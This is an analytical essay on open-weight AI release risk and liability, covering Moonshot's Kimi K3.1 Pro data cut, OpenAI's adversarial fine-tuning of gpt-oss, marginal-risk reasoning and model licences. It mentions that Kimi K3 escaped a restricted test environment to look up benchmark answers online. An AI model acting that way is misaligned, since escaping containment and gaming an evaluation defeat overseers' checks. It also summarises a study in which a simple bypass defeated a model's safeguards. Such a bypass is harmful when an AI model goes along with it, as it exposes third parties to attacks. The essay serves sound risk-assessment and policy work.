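Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained on everything. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for other models as well:

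| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data left in | 90.5% |

Training raised the score by 57 points with the security data and by 48 without it, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the new hacking ability apparently came from getting better at programming in general.

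Moonshot also started late, since its model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining is presumably still in the weights, whereas O'Brien and colleagues kept the material out from the beginning. Someone who wanted to restore the missing 9.5 points would be adding practice to a model that already had the underlying knowledge. That could still be expensive with a model of about 3 trillion weights, but the Deep Ignorance results give little reason to expect the same resistance to retraining here.

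Only Moonshot can repeat the comparison, because outsiders don't have the version trained on everything. They can test the released weights, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, did so within days. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4 per cent after a simple bypass that required no retraining. The test didn't measure how good the model's help was, but it shows that the safeguards will do little to stop anyone who wants to use the remaining 81 per cent.

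The British and American government institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once somebody had given it a way in. A model that scored 33.3 per cent on Moonshot's test therefore already had some real ability to do harm.

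### What the cut was worth

Moonshot gave up fairly little. It had to find and remove the data, and it lost the chance to publish the open model with the best score on its own hacking test. The model's general coding did not obviously suffer. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model above its open-weight rivals for overall ability (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

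Defenders lost something too, since security teams sometimes need to write exploits. But Moonshot's test uses flaws that are already public, which defenders can often fix by installing an update, while attackers need a working exploit. The greater loss may be in finding unknown flaws, especially in old software that nobody checks regularly. Moonshot argues that open models can help with this work, and the exploit score doesn't measure how much of that ability the cut removed. To make up for this loss, Moonshot could offer the untrimmed version on its own servers to vetted security teams, and it would then pay for the vetting.

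How much the public gained depends on what attackers need. If their targets resemble those in the test and any success will do, attackers who want 100 working exploits would have to try about 110 targets with the untrimmed model and 123 with the released one, which would hardly deter them. The difference is larger for an attack that needs five particular exploits in a row. If each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all five work falls from 61 to 35 per cent.

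Attackers can also use a different model. DeepSeek's was already available and scored 85.7 per cent, so although the cut lowered this model's score by 9.5 points, the best open model's score is only 4.8 points lower than it would have been without the cut. That is still a benefit, and it took little to achieve, but it doesn't make a model safe when anyone can download it and it still scores 81 per cent.

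### Why Moonshot did it, and what could stop the next company

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot may be sincere, but it also had commercial reasons to be careful. The week before, the Chinese government had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. The proposal probably came too late to affect how Moonshot trained the model, but the company may have expected such rules.

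Moonshot also had trouble abroad. Constantin reports that the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after escaping a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A company already under scrutiny has a lot to lose if criminals use its next model in a famous attack. Business customers may also prefer a supplier that governments are less likely to restrict. These private benefits could easily outweigh the cost of removing some data, if the model stays good at the coding work customers pay for.

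That condition limits how far a company will go voluntarily. Most of the hacking ability seems to come from general programming skill, so a much deeper cut would probably have to weaken the model's coding. Moonshot's lead over other open models is worth money, and customers can switch to DeepSeek. If Moonshot made the deeper cut alone, it would lose some customers to DeepSeek and attackers would switch too, so strangers would gain little. A rule covering all the leading open models would avoid this problem, but it would have to bind companies in several countries.

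Moonshot's promise also depends on what its competitors do. According to Maier, the company justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. As those models improve, Moonshot can publish weights with stronger hacking ability and still keep its promise. The policy delays the spread of a dangerous skill by some months, which gives defenders time to fix their software, but it sets no level of danger at which Moonshot would withhold the weights.

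## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the marginal risk argument

Moonshot defended its release by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with models that people could already use. OpenAI had made a more thorough comparison in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. It concluded that the release would add little to the existing risk, an addition researchers call the marginal risk. Marginal risk matters for who pays because a developer that adds almost no risk can argue that it owes almost nothing when someone gets hurt.

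### Testing the model an attacker would make

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that this tests only the model as released, while a determined attacker will change the weights first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, they trained harmful versions of it themselves.

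OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It removed only the refusals from one version of gpt-oss, and gave others extra training in biology or hacking as well. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability under its internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The researchers left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to the company's "High" level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help creating a known biological threat.

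OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company examined whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For the first question, OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, a closed model it had rated below High. For the second, it mainly used the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

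| Test of the harmful versions | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
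| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not tested |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance open models in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the harmful version of gpt-oss.

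The marginal risk argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. Extra hacking training barely helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. In biology, the harmful version was generally the most capable open model tested, and Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of dangerous ability.

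OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. During the testing, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and both did well enough to make gpt-oss look less exceptional. Without any change by OpenAI, these two models from other companies had reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

### What the test cost

OpenAI gives the imagined attacker's budget but not what it spent on the test. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU hours, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures for stripping GLM-5.3. If OpenAI spent $1 million, the low end of the attacker's budget, on computing for the test, that would be almost a quarter of the training cost. Spending that much could be a serious expense for a company with a smaller model or less money.

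The cost of safety testing included expert work as well as computing. Scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures that were not available online, and 12 independent experts answered questions about them to provide a human score for comparison. Outside reviewers, including the evaluation organisation METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. In July, the company had also delayed the release for more safety testing.

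The test may help OpenAI's reputation and its defence in any lawsuit, but much of the benefit went to others. The public gained some assurance, and rival developers could copy the method for free. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Neither company had the same testing expense.

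### What the test did not measure

The test covered biology and hacking, so it provides little evidence about fraud or harassment. It also measured only what the model could do. Estimating the damage people would do with it would require estimating how many would try, how many would succeed and how much each success would harm the victims.

The researchers may also have missed some of the model's capabilities, because their training data was limited, their software tools were fairly simple, and they did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

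The researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. A fairer comparison might have made the marginal risk of gpt-oss look smaller.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone might get from the public version by tricking it. But OpenAI still controls access to o3, so an open-weight model with the same score can pose a different risk.

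Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI relied on its own framework, without external oversight, and compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing. The outside reviewers provided some scrutiny, but OpenAI chose them and could reject their advice. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without the safeguards have since appeared, so OpenAI was right to assume that people would remove them.

### Marginal risk step by step

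The idea behind OpenAI's comparison was already familiar. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models and existing technology. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
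2. Work out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that existing harm and those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including by using AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A hypothetical example shows why the second and third steps matter. Suppose criminals write 1,000 phishing emails with a stripped model, but would have written 900 without it. If spam filters stop 95 per cent of phishing emails with or without the model, 50 get through instead of 45, so the model has added 5 delivered emails, not 1,000. But if the model's emails are more convincing and the filters stop only 90 per cent, 100 get through and the model has added 55. An assessor therefore has to check whether existing defences still work as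 well against the new threat.

The comparison should include the internet for the same reason. If a model merely repeats a fact from an encyclopedia, withholding the model does not keep the fact from anyone. The comparison should also include closed models, since their safeguards can fail. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

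A February 2024 paper examined two cases in detail. One was automated tools that find software flaws, where it found the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use AI as well, and there was no known evidence of criminals successfully using open models for this purpose. But the conclusion assumed that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved. GLM-5.3's success at writing exploits is a good reason to repeat the assessment.

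"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found considerable marginal risk for fake nudes. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, and one Telegram bot had used an older kind of AI to produce more than 100,000. Open image models made it much easier for someone without special skills to target a particular person. Recalling these models is not feasible because they can run on a phone or laptop, but it is feasible to act against model files made for abuse. The marginal risk framework can therefore be used to argue for intervention as well as against it.

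Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. They conclude that those six did not establish an increased risk from open models, not that they were wrong. Some of the paper's many contributors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which benefit from open models, but its method is clear enough for others to check.

They acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of, and does not make developers and platforms coordinate. A developer can complete all six steps and still not know whether to release its model.

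### How the US government used the idea

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024.

NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, the risk from other technologies such as search engines and less capable AI, and the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency wanted to avoid rules that treated open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives.

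NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for action, and track how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. It also recommended that the government be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

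The agency recognised that if it waits for evidence, proof that a model is too dangerous to release may arrive after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. OpenAI's test partly solves this problem because the company examined harmful versions before anyone else had the weights. A government that wanted the same information about every advanced model would have to persuade or compel developers to produce it.

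NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. This warning is hard to reconcile with the third condition, under which a new model exactly equal to an existing one adds no marginal risk. The condition is useful for judging what restricting one new model would achieve, but it is a poor test of whether the overall risk is acceptable.

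### Ten small increases

Wallace and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method. A series of releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level even if no single release made a large difference.

Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse of open models causes expected harm of $10 million a year. Ten developers then release models one after another, and each release adds 10 per cent to the existing total.

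| Release | Expected yearly harm afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $11.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Second | $12.1 million | $1.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Fifth | $16.1 million | $1.5 million | $6.1 million |
| Eighth | $21.4 million | $1.9 million | $11.4 million |
| Tenth | $25.9 million | $2.4 million | $15.9 million |

Each developer can truthfully describe its addition as small, yet together they have more than doubled the harm. Testing might not detect the individual additions. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error of several percentage points, so a real improvement of three points could look like chance, even though ten such improvements would add up to 30 points.

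One remedy is to compare every new model with the situation at the same fixed date. Another is to set an absolute limit. With a limit of $15 million a year, the first four releases would go ahead and the fifth would not. But the fifth developer might fairly complain that it alone has to hold back, even though the first four used up most of the allowance.

Defences can improve too, so yearly harm might fall after a release if software companies use new models to fix flaws quickly. An assessor who uses a fixed date therefore has to update the estimate of defences but not the starting level of harm. The table also leaves out the ten models' benefits, which could be large enough to justify some of the added harm.

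### When another model is just as good

A developer may reply that withholding its model would change nothing because an equally good one is already available. This is sometimes true, but the two models have to be equally good for the harmful purpose, not just on a general test. Cost and convenience matter too. gpt-oss-20b can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so more people can run it than a model that needs a data centre. Wallace and colleagues accept that how easily people can run or retrain a model might affect its risk, but they compare only test scores.

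The other model also has to be available already. Suppose Lab A's release would add $20 million of harm a year, and a rival, Lab E, will publish an equivalent model six months later. A's release adds $10 million of harm in those six months and nothing further once E's model is out.

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* casts doubt on restrictions by asking whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only affects who can use it easily. But limiting who can use it easily is often worthwhile, particularly against casual offenders such as many people who make fake nudes.

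The reply is even weaker when several developers use it at once. Suppose A and E are both deciding whether to publish. Either model alone would cause $20 million of harm a year, and both together would cause no more. A reasons that E will publish anyway, so its own release adds nothing. E reasons the same way about A. Both publish, each with an apparent marginal risk of zero, and strangers lose $20 million a year. Neither lab could have prevented this alone, but a rule binding both could have.

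*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes two developers that made different decisions. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of its updated R1 model, which scored higher on general benchmarks. The benchmarks do not show that R1 was equally dangerous, but the case shows that one company's caution may provide little protection.

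A's safeguards also lose much of their value if attackers can switch models, as happened when Moonshot cut its model's hacking ability. The reasoning that excuses A for releasing its model would then also excuse it for leaving out the safeguards. Every developer could end up offering no more protection than the least careful one.

### Does a small marginal risk mean a small bill?

In version one of the standard case, D uses a stripped copy of A's model to cause $50 million of damage. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that D would otherwise have found another model and done the same thing. A's release then accounts for only 10 per cent of the expected loss, or $5 million. Ignoring the little that B and D can pay, these are some ways to divide the bill:

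| Rule | A pays | Other developers pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owes nothing because its marginal risk was small | $0 | $0 | $50 million |
| A pays for the risk it added | $5 million | $0 | $45 million |
| A pays for all the damage | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| Ten developers of equally useful models share the bill | $5 million | $45 million | $0 |

If the only aim is to give A the right incentive to release or withhold its model, $5 million is about right. Making A pay $50 million would treat the release as ten times as harmful as it was, and might lead A to withhold a model that does more good than harm. But the victims have still lost $50 million, and although a small marginal risk can justify publishing a model, it doesn't necessarily justify leaving them to bear that loss.

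The shared bill compensates the victims in full, but it charges nine developers whose models D never used. It also gives developers little reason to be careful, unless those with better safeguards pay less. If some developers are in countries that refuse to take part, the others would have to pay more or the victims would receive less.

The $5 million figure also depends on a guess about what D would have done without A's model. A would have an incentive to claim that D had a 99 per cent chance of finding another model, which would reduce A's bill to $500,000. Since A can test its model before release, it seems fair to expect A to provide the evidence. Courts do not usually excuse someone who caused a loss just because somebody else could have caused it.

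The ten small increases are easier to deal with, because if every developer paid for the yearly harm that its own release added, the payments would cover the full $15.9 million. They would fall short if each developer treated its small increase as zero. With interchangeable models, however, every developer may owe nothing even when the added harm is calculated exactly. A rule based on marginal risk therefore needs another way to compensate victims when several developers' models could have done the same damage.

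### The 2026 dispute over restrictions

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as leading the effort, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) describes Microsoft as leading it. Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign on 24 July. Google and OpenAI, which both sell mostly closed models, joined the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

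The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

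Under that standard, protection comes only after someone has been harmed, a delay NTIA had warned about. The letter proposes public support for some of the costs of developing AI but does not mention compensation for victims. Many signatories, including Nvidia and Hugging Face, would gain from wider use of open models. CrowdStrike also signed, although its chief executive has called abliterated models problematic. A company can object to stripped copies without wanting to ban the originals.

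Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 27 July statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because the criminals who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

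Amodei objected mainly to the letter's optimism about safety. The signatories argued that wide access helps people build safeguards and defend themselves. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely, particularly in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. The letter's argument works better for software, where a company that finds a flaw can often fix it before anyone exploits it, so one answer for all open models would be a mistake.

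Anthropic instead supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. It also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Anthropic competes with cheap open models, so it could gain from rules that make open releases slower or more expensive. But the proposed tests would also apply to its own models, and less capable models would be exempt.

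Mandatory testing would make each developer pay for information that mainly benefits other people. It would also remove some of the advantage that DeepSeek and Alibaba gained by releasing models without tests like OpenAI's, but only if the Chinese government took part. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global. Testing would not compensate anyone harmed by a model that had passed.

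A commentary in Tech Policy Press takes a similar middle position. It opposes bans but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) adds that legal duties should match what each party knows and controls. On that principle, the law could reasonably require A to test its model before release, but not to monitor every copy afterwards.

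Others think restrictions could make people less safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that limiting access without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards informal channels and foreign providers. It cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite US export controls, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but they don't show how many do or whether the restrictions still reduced total use. An article in Just Security similarly argues that shutting down American open-weight development would shift users to Chinese models rather than slow China's progress.

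Özcan and colleagues favour a tiered approach, in which evidence of a model's safety determines how freely its developer may share it. Most models could remain open to everyone. Only verified researchers might get the weights of a model above a danger threshold, much as approved scientists access sensitive medical databases. Others could experiment with the model on a controlled system without downloading it.

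Developers would have to pay to check applicants and run these systems, and they would lose some of the users and publicity that a free download attracts. Researchers would face delays and paperwork. The protection would depend on every approved recipient keeping the weights secure. Meta limited access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights leaked online that March, and anyone could download them.

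## Use restrictions in model licences

A developer that publishes its weights loses technical control over them, but it can try to keep some legal control through the licence, the terms on which other people may use the model. Some licences contain use restrictions, clauses that forbid certain uses. A lawyer can draft these in a few hours, so they cost far less than filtering data or training for tamper resistance, and they don't make the model any less capable. How much they protect strangers depends on whom they bind and whether anyone enforces them.

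### Three kinds of licence

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, modify and share the model for free, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The licence also includes an acceptable use policy that users must follow. An earlier version, the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, forbids users from using the model for violence, child exploitation, fraud, malware, military purposes and much else, or letting others do so.

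That earlier policy has no rule against removing safeguards. Meta had added one by the release of Llama 3.2 in September 2024, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps it. The clause forbids intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, or helping anyone else to do so. Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the clause makes no exception for good-faith research. Repeating the TamperBench attacks on Llama 4 to test its safeguards would therefore break Meta's terms.

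Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are standard licences that allow free use and sharing but prohibit listed uses. Stability AI released its Stable Diffusion image models under such licences. Henderson and Lemley quote clauses against harassing people, exploiting vulnerable groups and spreading provable falsehoods to harm someone. One widely used version, OpenRAIL-M, also forbids using the model to give medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, modified or not, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. But OpenRAIL-M does not forbid removing safeguards, so a developer can remove them and publish the modified model without breaking the licence, provided the use restrictions still apply to the next user.

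MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive software licences that developers now also apply to AI models. They allow any use and require little more than keeping the original notices.

| | Llama 3.2 | OpenRAIL-M | MIT and Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids harmful uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forbids removing safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| What must accompany modified copies | The whole licence, including the use policy | The use restrictions | The original notices |
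| Developer disclaims liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of these licences limit the developer's liability. Meta's, for example, offers the model "as is", makes users responsible for the risks, and rules out claims for lost profits and indirect losses. It also requires users to indemnify Meta, which means they cover the cost if a third party sues Meta over what they did with the model. On paper, this makes modifiers pay for the harm they cause.

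A disclaimer binds only people who have accepted the licence. A fraud victim has usually never seen the licence, so the disclaimer doesn't stop them from suing the developer, though other obstacles might. Some bills in the US Congress would void certain liability waivers even between the developer and its users.

### What popular models use

Most of the popular open-weight models have no use restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0. Only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy, and 15 per cent had no explicit licence.

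Some developers combine a permissive licence with a separate use policy. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, mostly use Apache 2.0. Alibaba has published a usage policy, but neither the licence nor the models' description pages mention it. OpenAI also released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy.

Chae and colleagues doubt that separate use restrictions work alongside an Apache 2.0 licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, lists everything someone must do when passing on a copy, and doesn't require anyone to accept further terms. A developer that has already permitted every use will struggle to take back some of that permission in another document.

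Chae and colleagues found that DeepSeek applied its own licence, with use restrictions, to models it had trained itself. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training other companies' models on its own model's outputs. These carry an MIT licence but remain subject to the original models' terms, so a user who sees only "MIT" could easily miss restrictions that still apply.

Meta has since moved towards permissive terms. It kept the weights of Muse Spark private, then returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights intended for people's own computers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, so it comes without Meta's clause against removing safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the new licence as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old".

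Commercial pressure may be part of the reason developers drop use restrictions. A business can adopt a model under Apache 2.0 without having its lawyers review an unfamiliar licence, so a developer that insists on restrictions may lose customers to one that doesn't. How much third parties lose when a developer drops the restrictions depends on whether a court would have enforced them.

### Why copyright may not help

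A licence is strongest when the developer owns a copyright, because nobody may copy a protected work without permission and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. Someone who breaks the conditions, or never agreed to them, has no right to make the copy. Open-source software licences work this way.

Henderson and Lemley think weights probably don't qualify for copyright in the United States. The Copyright Office requires a human author who controlled the creative elements of the work. People choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a long procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

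A developer could reply that courts protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers no human can read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer wrote the original code and a compiler merely translated it, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

The developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. But most of that data belongs to other people, and gathering everything on the internet involves little creative choice. Claiming that the weights contain a protected collection of works would also be awkward for a company whose opponents in court argue that its model contains copies of their works.

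The software that runs the model probably qualifies for copyright, but this gives the developer little help because users can run the same weights with other software. No court has settled whether the weights themselves qualify, so a developer might still win but can't count on it.

### Why a contract may not reach the modifier

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads a Llama model from Meta's official page has to click to accept the terms, and US courts generally enforce such agreements. They are much more sceptical of terms behind a link the user never had to open.

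Meta's licence treats anyone who uses or distributes the model as having agreed to its terms. This may bind a company that clearly knew about the terms, but it is less likely to bind someone who downloaded a renamed copy from a stranger's page and never saw them. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and that many of these copies can be downloaded without agreeing to anything.

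Even a person who clicked "accept" may have a defence. Federal copyright law can override a contract claim under state law if the claim would in effect create a copyright that Congress chose not to grant. Courts in different parts of the country disagree about how broadly this rule applies. Henderson and Lemley expect it to override many clauses that bar competitors from training on a model's outputs. They think clauses against harmful uses are more likely to survive, because a ban on impersonating people, for instance, protects privacy and has little to do with copying.

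A ban on removing safeguards is harder to classify. Its purpose is safety, but it forbids altering the model, and control over altered versions is one of the main rights that copyright gives an owner. A developer who broke the ban could therefore argue that Meta is using a contract to claim a right that copyright law denies it. Someone who broke a clause against fraud could not make that argument.

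A developer that sued for breach of its licence might also recover little, because contract damages normally compensate the party whose contract was broken for its own loss. If someone uses a stripped model to steal money from a stranger's bank account, the developer has lost at most some reputation. Henderson and Lemley find it unclear what remedy a developer could get, and nothing in Meta's licence entitles the victim to a share of it.

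Other federal laws don't fill the gap. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but in the Copyright Office's view, bypassing a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, doesn't violate this ban. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes unauthorised access to computers. A few scholars have suggested that removing a model's refusals could count as unauthorised access to what the refusals blocked. Henderson and Lemley consider this a stretch, since the developer has already released the entire model.

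### How restrictions get lost

Meta's licence and RAIL both depend on every modifier passing the terms on. A careless modifier may forget, and one who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has little reason to attach terms that forbid doing so. Henderson and Lemley describe the loss of terms as common but give no figure.

Even a modest rate of loss would matter, because people often build on models that others have already modified. If, for illustration, four out of five modifiers kept the terms, only about a third of copies would still carry them after five rounds of modification. The fifth modifier might be honest and still not know that the original developer had forbidden anything.

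The developer may have a claim against whoever first removed the licence terms, but it would have to find that person. Meanwhile, people who received the model later can keep using it because they made no promise to the developer.

### Enforcement so far

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use clause, even where misuse was obvious. Almost all open image models have licences that would prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, for example, yet no developer had sued any of the many people who used the models to do so. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue companies that had adapted open models for this purpose, but relied on state law rather than the developers' licences.

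Meta tried takedown notices, which ask a host to remove material that infringes a copyright. It sent them to unofficial pages offering Llama weights, but gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. If copyright does not cover weights, those recipients may well have had a good case.

Developers of hosted models can enforce use restrictions more easily because they can close accounts. When a political group used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot imitating a US presidential candidate, OpenAI cited its usage policies and banned the responsible developer's account, without having to go to court or rely on copyright. Meta can terminate a user's licence, after which the user must delete the model, but Meta has no way to check a private computer. A user might also argue that termination ends their promise to cover third-party claims, because the licence's list of sections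 that survive termination omits the one containing that promise.

Meta's policy clearly forbids military use of Llama. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway, and treat the episode as evidence that licence terms are hard to enforce. If the allegations are true, Meta would first have to show that the users had accepted its terms and had not found a copy elsewhere. Its licence sends disputes to California courts, whose judgments would be very hard to enforce against the Chinese military. Meta would also have trouble quantifying its loss.

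The ban may still have influenced others. An American or European defence contractor has assets and a legal department, so it would probably avoid a model whose licence forbids military work. The restriction could therefore deter law-abiding companies while doing almost nothing about the users Meta was most worried about.

Developers also have reasons not to sue. Many of them trained their models on text from websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that online terms are binding could be used against them. A lawsuit over harmful use is also expensive for the developer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Henderson and Lemley suspect that companies will enforce clauses against competitors long before clauses against harm.

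### The open-source objection

Many programmers think a licence shouldn't restrict uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, requires that a licence not discriminate against any field of endeavour. A licence that excludes the military or medical uses is not open source under this rule. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, accordingly lists the Llama 4 licence as one that the Initiative doesn't recognise. The label matters commercially, and it matters legally in the European Union, where some exemptions depend on a model's licence being free and open-source.

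Practical arguments also support the rule. Someone who combines ten components can use the result for anything if all ten are open source, but has to compare ten lists of forbidden uses if each developer writes its own. Those lists can also be vague or too broad. Henderson and Lemley argue that blanket bans on medical uses could do real harm if they became common, and they worry about a few companies deciding what everyone may do with a technology that many people rely on for information. They add that restrictions can discourage honest researchers while doing little to stop criminals, who ignore them.

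Supporters of use restrictions reply that a rule can work without a lawsuit. Chae and colleagues argue that use policies create shared expectations, and that hosts can remove repeatedly misused models or limit access to them. Henderson and Lemley accept part of this. They say a business may obey a legally doubtful clause to avoid litigation, and they cite evidence that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't enforce it.

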